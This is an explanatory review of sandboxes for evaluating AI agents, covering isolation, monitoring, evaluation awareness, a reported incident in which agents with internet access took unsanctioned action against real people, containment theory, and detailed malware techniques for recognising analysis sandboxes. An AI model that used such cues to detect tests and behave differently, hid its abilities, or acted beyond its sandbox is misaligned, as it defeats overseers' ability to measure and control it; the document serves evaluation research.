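# Evaluation sandboxes for capable AI agents: isolation, monitoring and realism

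## What an evaluation sandbox is for

An evaluation sandbox is a closed computing environment in which researchers test an AI agent, meaning a language model that can use tools, such as a command line, and work through many steps without help. Researchers use it to find out whether an agent could do something dangerous, or would do it given the chance, without harming anyone outside. The sandbox has to contain the agent, record what it does, and resemble ordinary use closely enough for the results to apply there. Security analysts have long run malicious software in similar environments.

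### One run and its parts

*CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 100 tasks. In each task, the agent receives two compiled versions of a real program, one with a security flaw and one with the flaw fixed, but no source code or description of the flaw. The flawed version also runs as a service on another machine in the same closed network. That machine holds a flag, a secret string that is new for each run and owned only by the administrator account. The agent has to find the flaw, use it to break into the service, and submit the flag. OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.6, succeeded on 20 of the 100 tasks, averaging a little over two hours and about 283 tool calls per task.

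Each of those calls follows the same loop. The model writes a command, the evaluation software passes it to a machine in the sandbox, the machine runs it, and the output goes back to the model, which writes the next command. Wijayadi and colleagues ran this loop with Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. As AISI explains in *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, the model and Inspect stay outside the sandbox, and only the commands go in. An escape in this setting therefore means that the agent's commands, or the programs they start, act outside the boundary that the sandbox should enforce; the model need not copy itself out of anything.

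The machines inside a sandbox are usually containers, which are lightweight isolated environments that share the host machine's kernel, the core of its operating system. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, and software called a hypervisor keeps it separate from the host. *Isolation layers*, from the container company Docker, gives the separate kernel as the main difference between the two. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) has agents attack the Linux kernel itself, and it puts the target in a virtual machine because in a plain container the agents would be attacking the host's kernel. For tests of breaking out, described in *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, AISI puts the containers inside a hardened virtual machine, so an agent that escapes its container still has to escape the virtual machine.

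In CyberBinGym, only a network proxy connects to the outside. It allows traffic to the companies that serve the models and to a few standard software repositories, and blocks the rest. Wijayadi and colleagues also switched off the agents' web search, more to keep the score valid than to protect the public, because an agent that can look up a flaw has not shown that it can find the flaw itself.

In the final step, scoring, a program compares the string the agent submits with the real flag, but a match alone earns no credit. People then read the transcript, which records the run's inputs, reasoning, tool calls and outputs, and reject any flag the agent got by reaching into the test environment directly. Other benchmarks skip this review. In *Cybench* (2024), where the agent types commands in a Linux container and attacks separate task servers, the correct string earns full marks. *Beyond Success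 Rate* (2026) still scored the Cybench challenges by plain text matching.

Wang and colleagues' benchmark gives an idea of how much a score based only on captured flags can miss. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags. Reviewers (mostly AI agents, with people settling disagreements) read the transcripts and credited 120 of those to the flaw that the task was about. In the other 90 runs the agent found another way in, which is also an impressive ability but not the one under test.

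### Isolating, instrumenting, disguising

These parts do three jobs. The walls and the proxy isolate the agent. The logging and monitoring, or instrumentation, let evaluators see what happened. The third job is disguise, which means making the whole environment seem real to the agent. Doing one of these jobs better often means doing another worse.

Network access is the clearest example. Outbound access is any route, direct or through another service, by which the sandbox can reach systems outside it. Cutting all of it protects everybody outside, but real attackers use the internet to fetch tools and research their targets. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute deliberately gave agents open internet access in a cyber test to match what a capable human attacker could do. After some of those agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, AISI decided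 that each future grant of internet access would need an active justification.

A proxy that permits only a short list of sites narrows outbound access but does not end it. The sandbox can still reach the permitted services, and those services have connections of their own.

Turning off a container's network can still leave an agent with some internet access. AISI warns in *Sandboxing*, part of Inspect's documentation, that the setting applies only to processes inside the container, so a web-search tool, which runs outside it, keeps its access. The configuration Inspect generates by default turns the network off, but a custom configuration replaces it, and Docker allows outbound internet traffic by default. An evaluator therefore has to check the particular configuration before claiming that a sandbox has no internet access.

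Monitoring can reveal to an agent that it is being tested. If the evaluator's logging program runs inside the container, the agent may find it and recognize that an ordinary computer wouldn't have it. The evaluation software outside the container already handles every command, so it can log them without leaving a trace inside. However, this captures less detail, because a log of commands shows that the agent started a program but may show little of what the program did afterwards.

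Some visible monitoring helps a sandbox pass for a real system. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) lists poor representation of defensive monitoring among the weaknesses of capture-the-flag challenges, the hacking puzzles from which many AI tests derive. AISI moved from these to cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with several operating systems and security tools. An agent that finds monitoring on such a network learns little about whether it is being tested, because a real company's network would have monitoring too.

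An agent can recognize a test from the flag alone. In the Cybench challenges, the flag is typically a contest's abbreviation followed by a phrase in curly brackets, a format rarely seen outside hacking contests. Many tests of hacking skill are not disguised at all, and the task description may simply tell the agent to capture the flag. Whether it matters that the agent can recognize the test depends on what the test is for.

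### What recognition spoils

A capability evaluation, such as the flag hunts above, tests what a model can do when it tries. A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do when it has a choice. For instance, an evaluator might give an agent a routine office task, leave within reach a password that the task does not require, and see whether the agent uses it. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is in a test, and researchers call it "verbalised" when the model says so in its reasoning or answer.

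In a capability evaluation, a model that recognises the test might hide an ability, perhaps because a high score would bring restrictions. A successful break-in still proves the ability, whatever the agent believed about its surroundings, but a failure is much weaker evidence that the ability is missing. Failures are weak evidence even without deliberate concealment, because models sometimes stop trying for other reasons. Wang and colleagues counted 36 runs in which GPT-5.4 declined on safety grounds to continue, and Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early after judging that nobody could exploit the flaw. There is no sign that any of these models was concealing what it could do. But all such runs are counted as failures, along with those where the model tried hard and fell short, and a run where a model held back on purpose would be too.

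Recognition is a bigger problem for propensity evaluations because it casts doubt on both outcomes. A model that leaves the password alone may be behaving well because it is being tested, while one that takes it may have concluded that the office is simulated and that nothing it does there matters. AISI had the second problem in its own incident. It could not establish how far the agents had believed the scenario was fictional, and called the evidence mixed. Hiding the fact that it is a test is therefore close to essential for a propensity evaluation, but a capability evaluation can often do without this if the model makes an honest effort.

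### Tests with the safeguards off

A capability evaluation needs strong isolation because evaluators test the model without the filters that AI companies normally use to detect and block dangerous requests. Wang and colleagues measured how those filters affect a test of hacking ability. With OpenAI's default filters on, 88.2% of GPT-5.5's runs ended before the agent made a tool call, and in the rest it never got past initial exploration. With the filters off, the same model completed 120 of the 898 tasks, so a test with them on would have measured the filters rather than the model's hacking ability.

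Testing a model with its filters on is reasonable when evaluating a product, but it doesn't show what the model could do for somebody who got past them. Wang and colleagues therefore ran their main experiments under special access programmes, in which OpenAI and Anthropic switch off the filters for approved security research. Wijayadi and colleagues did the same, and AISI describes the practice as common in tests of the most advanced models. Switching off the filters doesn't remove refusals that a model learned in training, and GPT-5.4's remained.

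The agent in the sandbox is thus less restrained than the public version, and it has analysis tools and instructions to break into something. In ordinary use, a filter would probably stop a harmful action well before isolation was needed, but in the sandbox isolation may be the only safeguard. This makes any leak more serious, including a leak of records, since a transcript may contain a working attack on real software. In its guidance on this kind of testing, *Securing AI testing environments*, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warns organisations not to rely solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. Its advice includes limited permissions, credentials that operators can quickly revoke, and a rehearsed emergency shutdown.

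### Older theory

Lampson (1973) addressed part of this problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. He considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data. Ordinary access controls can stop the program from reading files it should not see, but not from passing the customer's data to the program's owner. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

He sorted the possible leaks into three classes. The first is storage, such as a file that the program writes and its owner later reads. The second is legitimate channels. His example is the bill for the service, which the owner has to see and which could carry a few bits of coded information. He called the third class covert channels, those "not intended for information transfer at all". For example, a program can signal to anyone watching the machine's speed by making the whole machine run slower or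 faster.

Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would close all of these channels. Lampson dismissed this rule as "quite impractical", because routine requests to the operating system also count as calls. He proposed instead to confine every program that the first one calls, unless the customer trusts it, and to have the operating system restrict the covert channels to a pattern the customer sets. He granted that this could take a lot of resources, and that some customers might prefer to accept a small leak and limit its size. Steven Lipner's 1975 reply was more pessimistic. According to a Purdue University lecture on the paper, Lipner concluded that system designers could close the storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but that closing the covert ones seemed to cause an unreasonable loss of performance.

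Lampson required only that a confined program be unable to leak information, and he accepted that confinement might break a program that otherwise worked. Someone testing an AI agent cannot accept this, because the test is meant to measure how the agent behaves when it is not confined.

Roman Yampolskiy applied Lampson's term to AI in 2012, and *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) turned the idea into a list of engineering requirements. The paper concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), a then-hypothetical system at least as capable as a human in every domain. The container had to block unintended communication channels and prevent the system from altering its own logs. It also needed tripwires, automatic checks that would shut the system down and that the system could neither remove nor inspect in detail. Researchers had to be able to repeat any run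 exactly, restore the hardware to a clean state afterwards, and keep simultaneous tests from communicating. No single mechanism met all these requirements, so the paper proposed using several layers of protection, with alarms between them to detect anything that got through one layer.

Two of their remarks still hold. They wrote that a system that knows it is being tested will probably want to pass, even if it lacks the property under test, and that the tests that would show whether testing is safe "are not necessarily safe themselves". None of the requirements on their list concerns disguising the container. They also thought that light measures, about as burdensome as using a software library, were enough for the research of their day, which was reasonable in 2016.

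Others doubted that containment could work at all. The survey *On Controllability of AI* (2020) collects several such opinions, including the philosopher David Chalmers's view that a truly leakproof system is "impossible, or at least pointless", because observers can learn nothing from a system that lets no information out. It also cites a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that containment is incomputable. The proof shows that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether running it will harm people. It does not settle whether an evaluator can contain one particular agent in one virtual machine. Chalmers's point is more useful in practice, because every evaluation has to let some information out, even if only a score.

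### Two questions for any case

The value of a sandbox test, whether of a computer virus or an AI agent, depends largely on whether the subject could detect that it was in a sandbox and whether it could get out. The two are independent. A program may recognise a sandbox that it cannot escape, in which case nobody outside is harmed but the results are doubtful. An agent may also escape while still treating everything around it as part of the test.

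The second question needs some care because an agent can get out of a sandbox in more than one way. It can break through a boundary that its evaluators meant to hold, or it can use access that they left open, on purpose or by mistake. Both routes can lead to the same harm to people outside the sandbox, but strengthening the boundary only addresses the first.

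## How malware recognises an analysis sandbox

Security analysts had to worry about programs detecting a sandbox long before anyone tested AI agents. Malware writers have worked for about two decades on ways to recognise the machines analysts use to study malware.

Analysts can study a suspect program by reading its code, but malware authors make this slow by compressing, encrypting or scrambling it. Analysts therefore often run the program in a sandbox and watch which files, settings and network connections it touches. They also use sandboxes because there are far too many samples for people to examine by hand. *Malware Dynamic Analysis Evasion Techniques*, a 2018 survey by Afianian, Niksefat and colleagues, cites the antivirus company McAfee as receiving more than 600,000 new samples a day. An automated sandbox runs a sample for a few minutes, records what it does, then returns to a clean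 state and starts on the next.

### Split personality

Most evasion exploits two limits of this routine. The sandbox can run each sample for only a short time, and it records only what the program does in that time, not what it would have done under other conditions. As Afianian and colleagues point out, a program that does nothing harmful during the analysis will pass as harmless.

Researchers say a program has a "split personality" if it behaves differently in different environments. Malware of this kind attacks on a victim's computer, but behaves harmlessly or stops when it finds signs of analysis. *Towards an Understanding of Anti-virtualization and Anti-debugging Behavior in Modern Malware* (Chen, Andersen and colleagues, 2008) describes one variant of the Storm Worm, which was widespread at the time. On an ordinary computer, the variant unpacked two files, ran one and changed a setting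 to disable the Windows firewall. In a virtual machine, it changed the setting but unpacked nothing. Under a debugger, a tool that lets an analyst pause a program and inspect it step by step, it quit almost at once without changing anything.

Afianian and colleagues divide the tactics malware uses to evade automated sandboxes into those that depend on detection and those that don't. The first group includes fingerprinting, which means identifying an environment by its distinctive traces, and what they call a reverse Turing test, in which the program checks whether a human is using the machine. It also includes targeted malware, which looks for its victim rather than for a sandbox. Stuxnet, for example, stayed dormant unless it found a particular industrial control system.

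Tactics in the second group work even in a sandbox that looks perfectly real. A program can wait until the analysis time has run out, or stay inactive until a certain date or a command from its author. "Fileless" malware runs from memory after exploiting a flaw in other software, so there may be no file to submit for analysis. Because of these tactics, a run with no malicious behaviour is weak evidence that a program is harmless, even if the program did not detect the sandbox.

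### What gives a sandbox away

Chen and colleagues sorted the traces by whether they appear in the hardware, the environment a program runs in, the installed applications, or the machine's behaviour. Afianian and colleagues kept this scheme and added a category for the network.

Virtual hardware is the most obvious source of clues. A virtual machine's simulated devices and their drivers often carry the name of the company that made the hypervisor. Operators also want to run as many sandboxes as they can on one server, so each gets little memory and perhaps a single processor, which is unusual in a modern computer. Even researchers measuring evasion had to economise in this way. In *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques*, Maffia, Nisi and colleagues (2021) ran 150 virtual machines on one server and gave each one processor and two gigabytes of memory.

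Malware can detect both virtual machines and monitoring by measuring how long operations take. A hypervisor has to intercept certain operations, which takes time. Monitoring software adds its own delays, and a debugger that steps through a program slows it down enormously.

Monitoring tools leave other traces, such as files, settings, running processes and changes in memory. Moving the tools out of the machine avoids many of these traces, but the tools then record less detail, as with logging for AI agents. Some traces are easy to remove, for instance by renaming a process. However, Afianian and colleagues observe that most such fixes are reactive, because the defender first has to learn which trace the malware is looking for.

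An automated sandbox has no human user, and this is harder to fix. Some malware does nothing until it detects signs of a user. Operators can simulate mouse movements and typing, but malware can recognise movements that are too quick or too regular for a person. Afianian and colleagues think there are nearly endless possible tests of this kind. When they wrote, fingerprinting was still more common, though checks for a human user were spreading.

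Operators often block or simulate a sandbox's internet connection so that malware cannot attack anyone outside. This isolation can also reveal the sandbox, because the malware may detect that the connection does not behave normally.

### Why a virtual machine that works can still be recognised

Garfinkel, Adams and colleagues (2007) argued in *Compatibility is Not Transparency* that it was infeasible to build a hypervisor that no program could tell from physical hardware. Some researchers had hoped that such a hypervisor would remove all traces of the virtual machine. Two of the paper's four authors worked at VMware and XenSource, which made hypervisors.

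They thought the hope came from mistakenly inferring that, because a virtual machine runs ordinary software correctly and at nearly full speed, making it indistinguishable from a physical machine is only a small further step. To run software correctly, a virtual machine only has to match a physical one in the respects on which the software depends. It can differ in every other respect, and its makers often have good reasons to let it.

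VMware's product always presented the same old chipset, whatever processors the host had, so a virtual machine could appear to combine two AMD Opteron processors and 8 GB of memory with an Intel motherboard from the 1990s. Operating systems ran well on this implausible hardware because they never needed to inspect the chipset closely. Simulating a wider range of modern devices would have required continual engineering work, and any mistake in a simulated device would have given malware another way to detect the virtual machine.

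A hypervisor also uses some of the machine's resources, such as space in the processor's caches, so a program inside the virtual machine has slightly less than the hardware should provide. To hide this fully, the hypervisor would have to simulate the cache for every memory access, which would make the virtual machine impractically slow.

Timing is the hardest sign of a virtual machine to hide. Some operations take longer in a virtual machine and others are quicker, so the ratios between them differ from those on a physical machine, as does the variation from one run to the next. Faster hardware doesn't remove these differences. The hypervisor can falsify the clock to cover its delays, but it then has to falsify consistently everything else that a program could use as a clock. In the extreme case, this means simulating the whole computer cycle by cycle, and Garfinkel and colleagues put the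 slowdown from such simulation at about 25,000 times. Even this fails once the machine is on a network, because a program can compare its own speed with events elsewhere. The more time the hypervisor spends falsifying local timing, the larger that discrepancy becomes.

Garfinkel and colleagues considered a determined adversary and a hypervisor designed only to avoid notice. They deliberately left out active countermeasures, such as altering a suspect program to disable its checks, because a defender can only disable checks that are already known. Much malware does rely on known checks, so disguise can still work against it, but the paper rules out a virtual machine that is safe from checks nobody has thought of yet. Its examples come from 2007 hardware, but the underlying reason remains that customers want speed from a hypervisor and have little use for disguise.

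### A machine without a past

Suppose that analysts did manage to hide the hypervisor and all their tools. Malware might still notice that nobody had ever used the computer.

Earlier work had concentrated on how sandboxes are configured. In *SandPrint* (2016), Yokoyama, Ishii and colleagues submitted a measuring tool to 20 analysis services, identified 76 different sandboxes, and trained a classifier to tell them from ordinary computers. But many of the features they used were fixed settings that an operator could vary. In *Spotless Sandboxes* (2017), Miramirkhani, Appini and colleagues proposed that attackers could still detect a sandbox after such changes by checking for "wear and tear", the leftovers of ordinary use, such as browsing history, old log entries, temporary files and the remains of uninstalled programs. A sandbox has few of these because it returns to a clean state after every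 sample.

The researchers wrote a small program that counted such leftovers without collecting their contents, and gathered results from 270 computers in real use. Most of these belonged to workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and the owners came from 35 countries. For comparison, the researchers submitted the program to public malware-analysis services and ran it on 22 fresh installations of Windows. They received data from 98 sandboxes. Fifty of these belonged to a popular search engine to which they had not submitted the program, but whose crawlers had followed a link to it, downloaded it and run it.

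On average, the browsers on the real computers had recorded about two thousand times as many distinct web addresses as those in the sandboxes. The researchers trained a set of simple decision trees on half of the sandboxes, all the fresh installations and 71 of the users' computers. In a test on the other 49 sandboxes and another 49 users' computers, the trees classified 92.86% of the machines correctly. They misclassified two sandboxes as real computers and five real computers as sandboxes.

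They deliberately built in this imbalance by treating the first kind of mistake as ten times as bad as the second. If malware attacks inside a sandbox, antivirus companies can learn to recognise it and protect all their customers, whereas malware that wrongly spares a real computer loses only one victim.

Correcting a few traces would not have made the sandboxes much harder to detect. The researchers repeatedly removed the most useful measure and retrained the classifier, and accuracy was still above 90% after 20 removals. Classifiers that used only one category, such as network or browser traces, also did about as well as the classifier that used every measure.

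The exact accuracy figure needs some caution, because about half of the sandboxes belonged to the one search engine. Some of these were in the training data and others in the test, so the method might do worse against an unfamiliar operator. The two groups also ran different versions of Windows. More than half of the users' computers had version 8.1 or 10, but only two of the 98 sandboxes did, and some of the measured differences may come from that rather than from use. The study also shows only what malware could do, and Miramirkhani and colleagues mention only early signs that malware was already doing it, such as checks for recently opened documents.

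Even so, the study changed what a convincing sandbox requires. Until then, operators had mostly tried to hide signs of the sandbox, and the most thorough solution was to run malware on a physical computer without a hypervisor. But malware that checks for wear and tear can also detect a freshly restored physical computer, because it has no history either. An operator has to fake a history and make its parts consistent. Miramirkhani and colleagues could estimate the age of a user's computer fairly well from the traces that use had left on it. When they applied the same method to the sandboxes, the estimates were often far below the age that the system reported. Adding a plausible number of cookies to an old installation is therefore not enough if its logs and installed programs still look new.

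They suggested two remedies, copying a real person's computer or simulating long use on a fresh one, but tested neither. A copy would contain private information and gradually go out of date, and it was unclear how realistic a simulated history would be. Anyone who builds a mock company network to test an AI agent also has to make up a history of use for the network.

### How common evasion is

Published estimates of how much malware evades analysis range from 0.03% to almost 90%, largely because researchers counted different things. The lowest figure, which Maffia and colleagues quote from a 2009 study of 901,294 samples, covers only techniques aimed at one sandbox, Anubis. Qualys' *How Malware Employs Anti-Debugging, Anti-Disassembly and Anti-Virtualization Technologies* (2012) gives a figure near the top of the range, 88.96%. Qualys found that attempts to detect virtual machines were by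 far the most common type, but its total also includes methods that only make code harder to read, which a program can use without checking where it is running.

Chen and colleagues ran 6,900 malware samples from 2006 and 2007 for two minutes each on an ordinary computer, in a virtual machine and under a debugger, and compared the lasting changes each sample made to the system. They excluded samples with incomplete records and samples that did nothing harmful on the ordinary computer, which left 6,222. Only 2.7% of these did less harm in the virtual machine (about 4% counting samples that crashed there), compared with 39.9% under the debugger.

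A program might do less in a virtual machine because it has recognised the virtual machine, or because it happens not to work there. In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues planted a few false traces of virtual machines and debuggers on an ordinary computer that was running neither, and 610 of 6,205 malware samples then did less harm. At least some malware was therefore reacting to the traces themselves.

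Maffia and colleagues looked for the checks themselves instead of their effects. Their collection of 183,340 Windows programs included 9,871 benign programs and 100,000 malware samples, 20,000 from each year from 2016 to 2020. They inserted monitoring code into each program as it ran to recognise 53 published techniques. When a check would have exposed their own system, they gave the program a false answer so that it would keep running and reveal any further checks.

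Of the malware from 2016 that ran, 32.0% used at least one of the techniques. The rate fell to 29.8% in 2018 and rose to 40.4% in 2020. Evasive samples used only about two techniques each on average. The rate was 29.6% for malware from groups that attack chosen targets, although one might expect these groups to be the most careful. In nearly three-quarters of the malware, little happened before the first check and most of the visible activity came after the last one, as one would expect of malware that behaves differently under analysis.

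The 40% figure includes malware that may not be able to recognise a sandbox. The most common technique in the 2016–2020 samples detects nothing and instead alters the program's own image in memory, to hinder an analyst who later tries to extract it. Many checks also have innocent uses, and 8.4% of the benign programs counted as evasive too. The researchers had already excluded four very common checks, because in about 92% of cases a program behaved the same whatever the result. One of those four appeared in more than 55% of the programs in every collection, including the benign ones, so keeping it would have raised the rates considerably. The method can also undercount evasive programs, because it misses any technique that nobody has published.

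Galloro, Polino and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematical and longitudinal study of evasive behaviors in windows malware*, covered a longer period and more evasion techniques. They looked for 92 techniques in 45,375 malware samples from 2010 to 2019 and compared the results with popular legitimate programs. They found that evasive malware increased slightly over the ten years, by 12%, while the techniques it used changed much more. Both long-run studies show modest growth in evasion.

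All these rates also count every sample equally, however often it attacks. Chen and colleagues could match 101 of their samples to a log of real attacks on decoy computers. Samples that did less under a debugger accounted for 93.9% of the attacks, and those that did less in a virtual machine for 17.3%. The researchers warned that such a small overlap might be biased, but it suggests that the share of samples that behave this way can differ a lot from the share of real attacks they account for.

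### When the real targets are virtual

The techniques changed partly because virtual machines became common in business, so finding one was no longer good evidence of analysis. A debugger is still strong evidence, because ordinary users seldom run programs under one. Garfinkel and colleagues predicted in 2007 that malware that avoided virtual machines would soon miss many commercial, military and institutional targets, and that malware writers would eventually want their programs to run on virtual machines anyway.

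The figures from Maffia and colleagues fit this prediction. Between 2016 and 2020, checks for virtual machines became less common and checks for debuggers became more common. A check for one brand of virtual network card was the most common technique in 2016 and 2017, but fell to eighth in 2018 and was no longer in the top 20 by 2020. Maffia and colleagues offer the spread of virtual servers only as a possible explanation. Checks of memory and disk space also declined, and virtual servers are a less obvious reason for that.

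A study that looks mainly for virtual-machine checks will report that evasion is falling even if malware writers have only switched to other cues. Malware that runs in a virtual machine can still hide its malicious behaviour when it detects a debugger, no user activity, or a computer with no signs of past use.

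## How analysts hid and contained their malware sandboxes

Some analysts responded to evasive malware by hiding the sandbox better. They moved their monitoring tools out of the malware's reach, switched to physical computers, or made a machine look as though somebody used it. Others accepted that malware would recognise some sandboxes, and looked for programs that reacted to being in one. All of them had to decide how much of the internet the malware could access.

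### Watching from outside the guest

Monitoring tools leave traces in the guest, the operating system inside a virtual machine. *Ether* (Dinaburg, Royal and colleagues, 2008) moved the whole analysis out of the guest and into the hypervisor. The goal was transparent analysis, which means observing a program without the program noticing. Ether used Intel processors' built-in support for virtual machines, so most of the malware's instructions ran directly on the real processor. This also avoided the errors of emulators, which imitate a processor in software and sometimes get an obscure instruction wrong.

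Ether's designers set five conditions for transparency. The analysis tool must have more privileges than the malware, and ordinary programs must have no access to its side effects. Instructions must have the same effects as on a real processor, the machine must handle errors and requests to the operating system in the same way, and everything must take the same time. *Efficient Detection of Split Personalities in Malware* (2010), by Balzarotti, Cova and colleagues, examines each condition. Virtual machines meet the first two easily, but Balzarotti and colleagues thought identical timing impossible, much as Garfinkel and colleagues had argued in 2007. Ether's designers set part of this problem aside by excluding malware that checks the time against an outside clock.

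Ether could be detected even with that exclusion. In 2011 Pék, Bencsáth and Buttyán presented nEther, which detects Ether from inside the guest. According to Lindorfer, Kolbitsch and Milani Comparetti, in *Detecting Environment-Sensitive Malware* (2011), nEther used local timing checks, so it needed no outside clock. Later systems built on the same processor features could also be detected. *Detecting Hardware-Assisted Virtualization* (2016) describes methods that detected all 31 public malware sandboxes tested, as well as a commercial product with anti-evasion features.

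Ether was also slow when it recorded much detail. Balzarotti and colleagues timed the compression of a one-kilobyte file. It took 1.6 seconds in a virtual machine that logged only system calls (a program's requests to the operating system). It took 4.3 seconds in Anubis, their own emulator-based analysis service, and 77.3 seconds in Ether when it recorded every write to memory. Ether ran faster when it logged only system calls, but they considered this too little for a full report. Even Anubis, which was much faster than Ether at its most detailed, could not keep up with the several thousand samples it received each day.

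Slow monitoring can also change the results. Lindorfer and colleagues found that very detailed monitoring slowed some malware so much that its connections to servers timed out. The malware then showed less network activity, even if it had not detected the monitoring.

### Physical machines

*BareCloud* (Kirat, Vigna and Kruegel, 2014) removed the hypervisor and ran malware on a cluster of physical computers. It therefore needed another way to restore each computer after a run, and a way to observe the malware without installing anything alongside it.

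They solved the first problem by keeping each computer's disk on a storage server and replacing the changed disk with a clean copy after each run. They solved the second by comparing the disk's contents before and after the run and recording network traffic from outside the computer. Because Windows also changes files by itself, they first ran a program that did nothing, then subtracted the changes it showed from the malware's results. The small program that launched the malware deleted itself immediately afterwards.

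BareCloud recorded only network traffic and lasting changes to the disk, so analysts could not see which processes the malware started or what it did in memory. Kirat and colleagues argued that malware can do little serious harm without leaving a lasting change or contacting another machine. Analysts could tell from these records whether a sample had acted, but often could not explain how.

The researchers ran 110,005 samples, collected over four months from July 2013, on the physical computers and in three other systems: Ether, Anubis and an ordinary virtual machine. BareCloud identified 5,835 as evasive. The researchers had selected samples that seemed likely to be interesting, including some that had done very little in Anubis, so this figure does not show how common evasion is. They had also chosen a strict threshold, which gave no false alarms on 230 samples they had classified by hand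 but found only about 40% of the evasive ones.

Of the 5,835 evasive samples, 4,562 (78%) made no lasting change in Ether but did in at least one of the other systems. Some may have failed to run in Ether, but Kirat and colleagues examined such samples by hand and found that many had detected simulated devices that Ether took from an emulator. Others had detected the delays caused by logging. Ether's core design hid the monitoring fairly well, but the malware also had access to everything else in the virtual machine.

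Malware might also recognise a physical sandbox by the driver for its remote disk or the identifying number of its network card, which is easy to change in a virtual machine but harder to change in real hardware. Simulating a user is difficult if no helper program may remain on the computer. BareCloud also had no way to speed up malware that waited before acting. These problems make physical machines expensive to run for what analysts learn from them, and such machines have remained rare. In *SoK*, Alrawi, Yong Wong and colleagues reviewed 84 papers that used malware sandboxes and found that none of the 38 studies observing known malware had used physical machines.

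### Comparing behaviour across environments

Another approach is to run the same program in several environments and see whether it behaves differently. This works if the program identifies one environment as a sandbox but not another. None of the environments has to be perfect, and the analyst doesn't need to know what gave a sandbox away.

However, malware often behaves differently from one run to the next for other reasons. It may choose a random file name, or a server may return a different response. Balzarotti and colleagues therefore recorded a first run, including every response the operating system gave the program, and replayed those responses when they ran the program in a second environment. Since the inputs were the same, they attributed any remaining difference to the processor's behaviour or to timing.

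They tested this on ten malware samples that contained no known checks for virtual machines. Five of the ten behaved differently in the two environments without the recorded answers, and none did with them. They also modified the source code of SDBot, a program for controlling hijacked computers, to make six versions, each with a different check for virtual machines. The original made 1,905 system calls in the environment where they recorded it, while each altered version stopped after 460 in the virtual machine it was checking for.

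Recording and replaying added only about 1% to the running time, so an analyst could screen every sample this way and save a slow system like Ether for the suspicious ones. The prototype could not follow programs that split into several processes, and it handled some random choices badly. Balzarotti and colleagues expected these failures to cause missed evasion less often than false alarms, which waste time.

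Lindorfer and colleagues used repeated runs instead of recorded answers. Their system, Disarm, ran each sample three times in each of four sandboxes and listed the lasting changes and network contacts in every run. It removed differences that had nothing to do with the malware, such as user names. It then measured the distance between any two runs, *a* and *b*, as

1 − (number of actions in both *a* and *b*) ÷ (number of actions in *a* or *b* or both).

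The distance between two runs ranges from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have nothing in common. For each pair of sandboxes, Disarm took the largest distance between a run in one and a run in the other. It then subtracted the largest distance between two runs in the same sandbox. The sample's evasion score was the highest result for any pair, and Disarm flagged scores above 0.4.

Suppose a program makes five lasting changes in its first run in sandbox A and repeats four of them in its second. The distance between these runs is 1 − 4/5 = 0.2. In each of two runs in sandbox B, the program makes just one of those four changes and quits, both times the same one, so the distance between those runs is 0. The largest distance between a run in A and a run in B is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. The score is therefore 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and Disarm flags the program.

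Suppose a second program always makes the same two changes and then contacts three servers, which are new in every run. Any two runs share two actions out of eight, so their distance is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. The distance is the same within a sandbox as between sandboxes, so the score is 0. A method that treated every difference as evasion would flag this program too.

That correction made a large difference. Disarm flagged 431 of 1,686 samples, or about 26%. Counting any difference in lasting changes between sandboxes would have raised the total to 990, or 59%. About a quarter of the samples differed even between runs in the same sandbox. Lindorfer and colleagues criticised the 2008 study by Chen and colleagues for ignoring this variation, so some of the evasion in that study may have been chance. AI agents also vary from run to run, so comparing their behaviour in a test and in ordinary use requires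 a similar baseline for that variation.

A high score still doesn't prove that a program recognised a sandbox. Lindorfer and colleagues examined 185 samples by hand and found 43 that behaved differently in at least one of the four sandboxes. Of these, 23 evaded one of the two monitoring systems. The other 20 reacted to something else about the installation, including ten that needed a software package only one sandbox had and four that did not work on German-language Windows. These findings were still useful because they showed the researchers what to install. The researchers also found at least 30 samples that disabled the monitoring driver inside the guest, which supports Ether's design of monitoring from outside it.

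Comparing a program's behaviour across environments fails when the program recognises all of them, because it then behaves harmlessly in each. Disarm's four sandboxes had similar network connections and ran in the same emulator, so they shared some signs that a program could use to recognise them. BareCloud reduced this problem by adding a physical computer to the comparison. In its large test, 2,530 samples made lasting changes on the physical computer but in none of the other three systems, so comparing only those three could have missed them.

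### Making the machine look used

Miramirkhani and colleagues did not test their remedies for machines that look unused, and other researchers added signs of use without measuring the effect. Kirat and colleagues gave their machines saved passwords, browsing history and documents, and said this triggered malware behaviour they would otherwise have missed. Alrawi and colleagues describe a 2017 study that built eight machines for different imaginary owners, including a doctor, a gamer and a bank teller, to attract people who control malware remotely.

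Alrawi and colleagues then tested 1,471 recent samples from eight malware families in two sandboxes. One followed the advice they had drawn from the literature, with simulated mouse and keyboard activity, 18 extra programs, 280 fake documents, and saved passwords and cookies. The other had mostly default settings. Each sample ran for up to two minutes in each sandbox, and the researchers looked for signs they knew each family should produce.

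The prepared sandbox showed more in all four categories:

| Type of activity | Increase over the default sandbox |
|---|---|
| Files | 1.6 times |
| Network contacts | 4.5 times |
| Changes to the Windows settings database | 4.6 times |
| Markers malware sets to avoid running twice | 11.3 times |

The largest increase partly reflects a very low starting point, since the default sandbox recorded those markers for only two families. Even so, nearly half of the samples of AgentTesla, a common family, contacted a malicious address in the prepared sandbox, while none did in the default one.

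This experiment doesn't show how much the simulated user or the fake history contributed, because the two sandboxes were different products. The prepared sandbox was a commercial product that monitored malware from outside the guest, and the default one was Cuckoo, a free product. Some of the improvement must come from those differences. For example, one malware family failed to contact its servers in the default sandbox because it had detected the virtual machine. A fair test of simulated use would keep the same product and monitoring and change only the signs of use.

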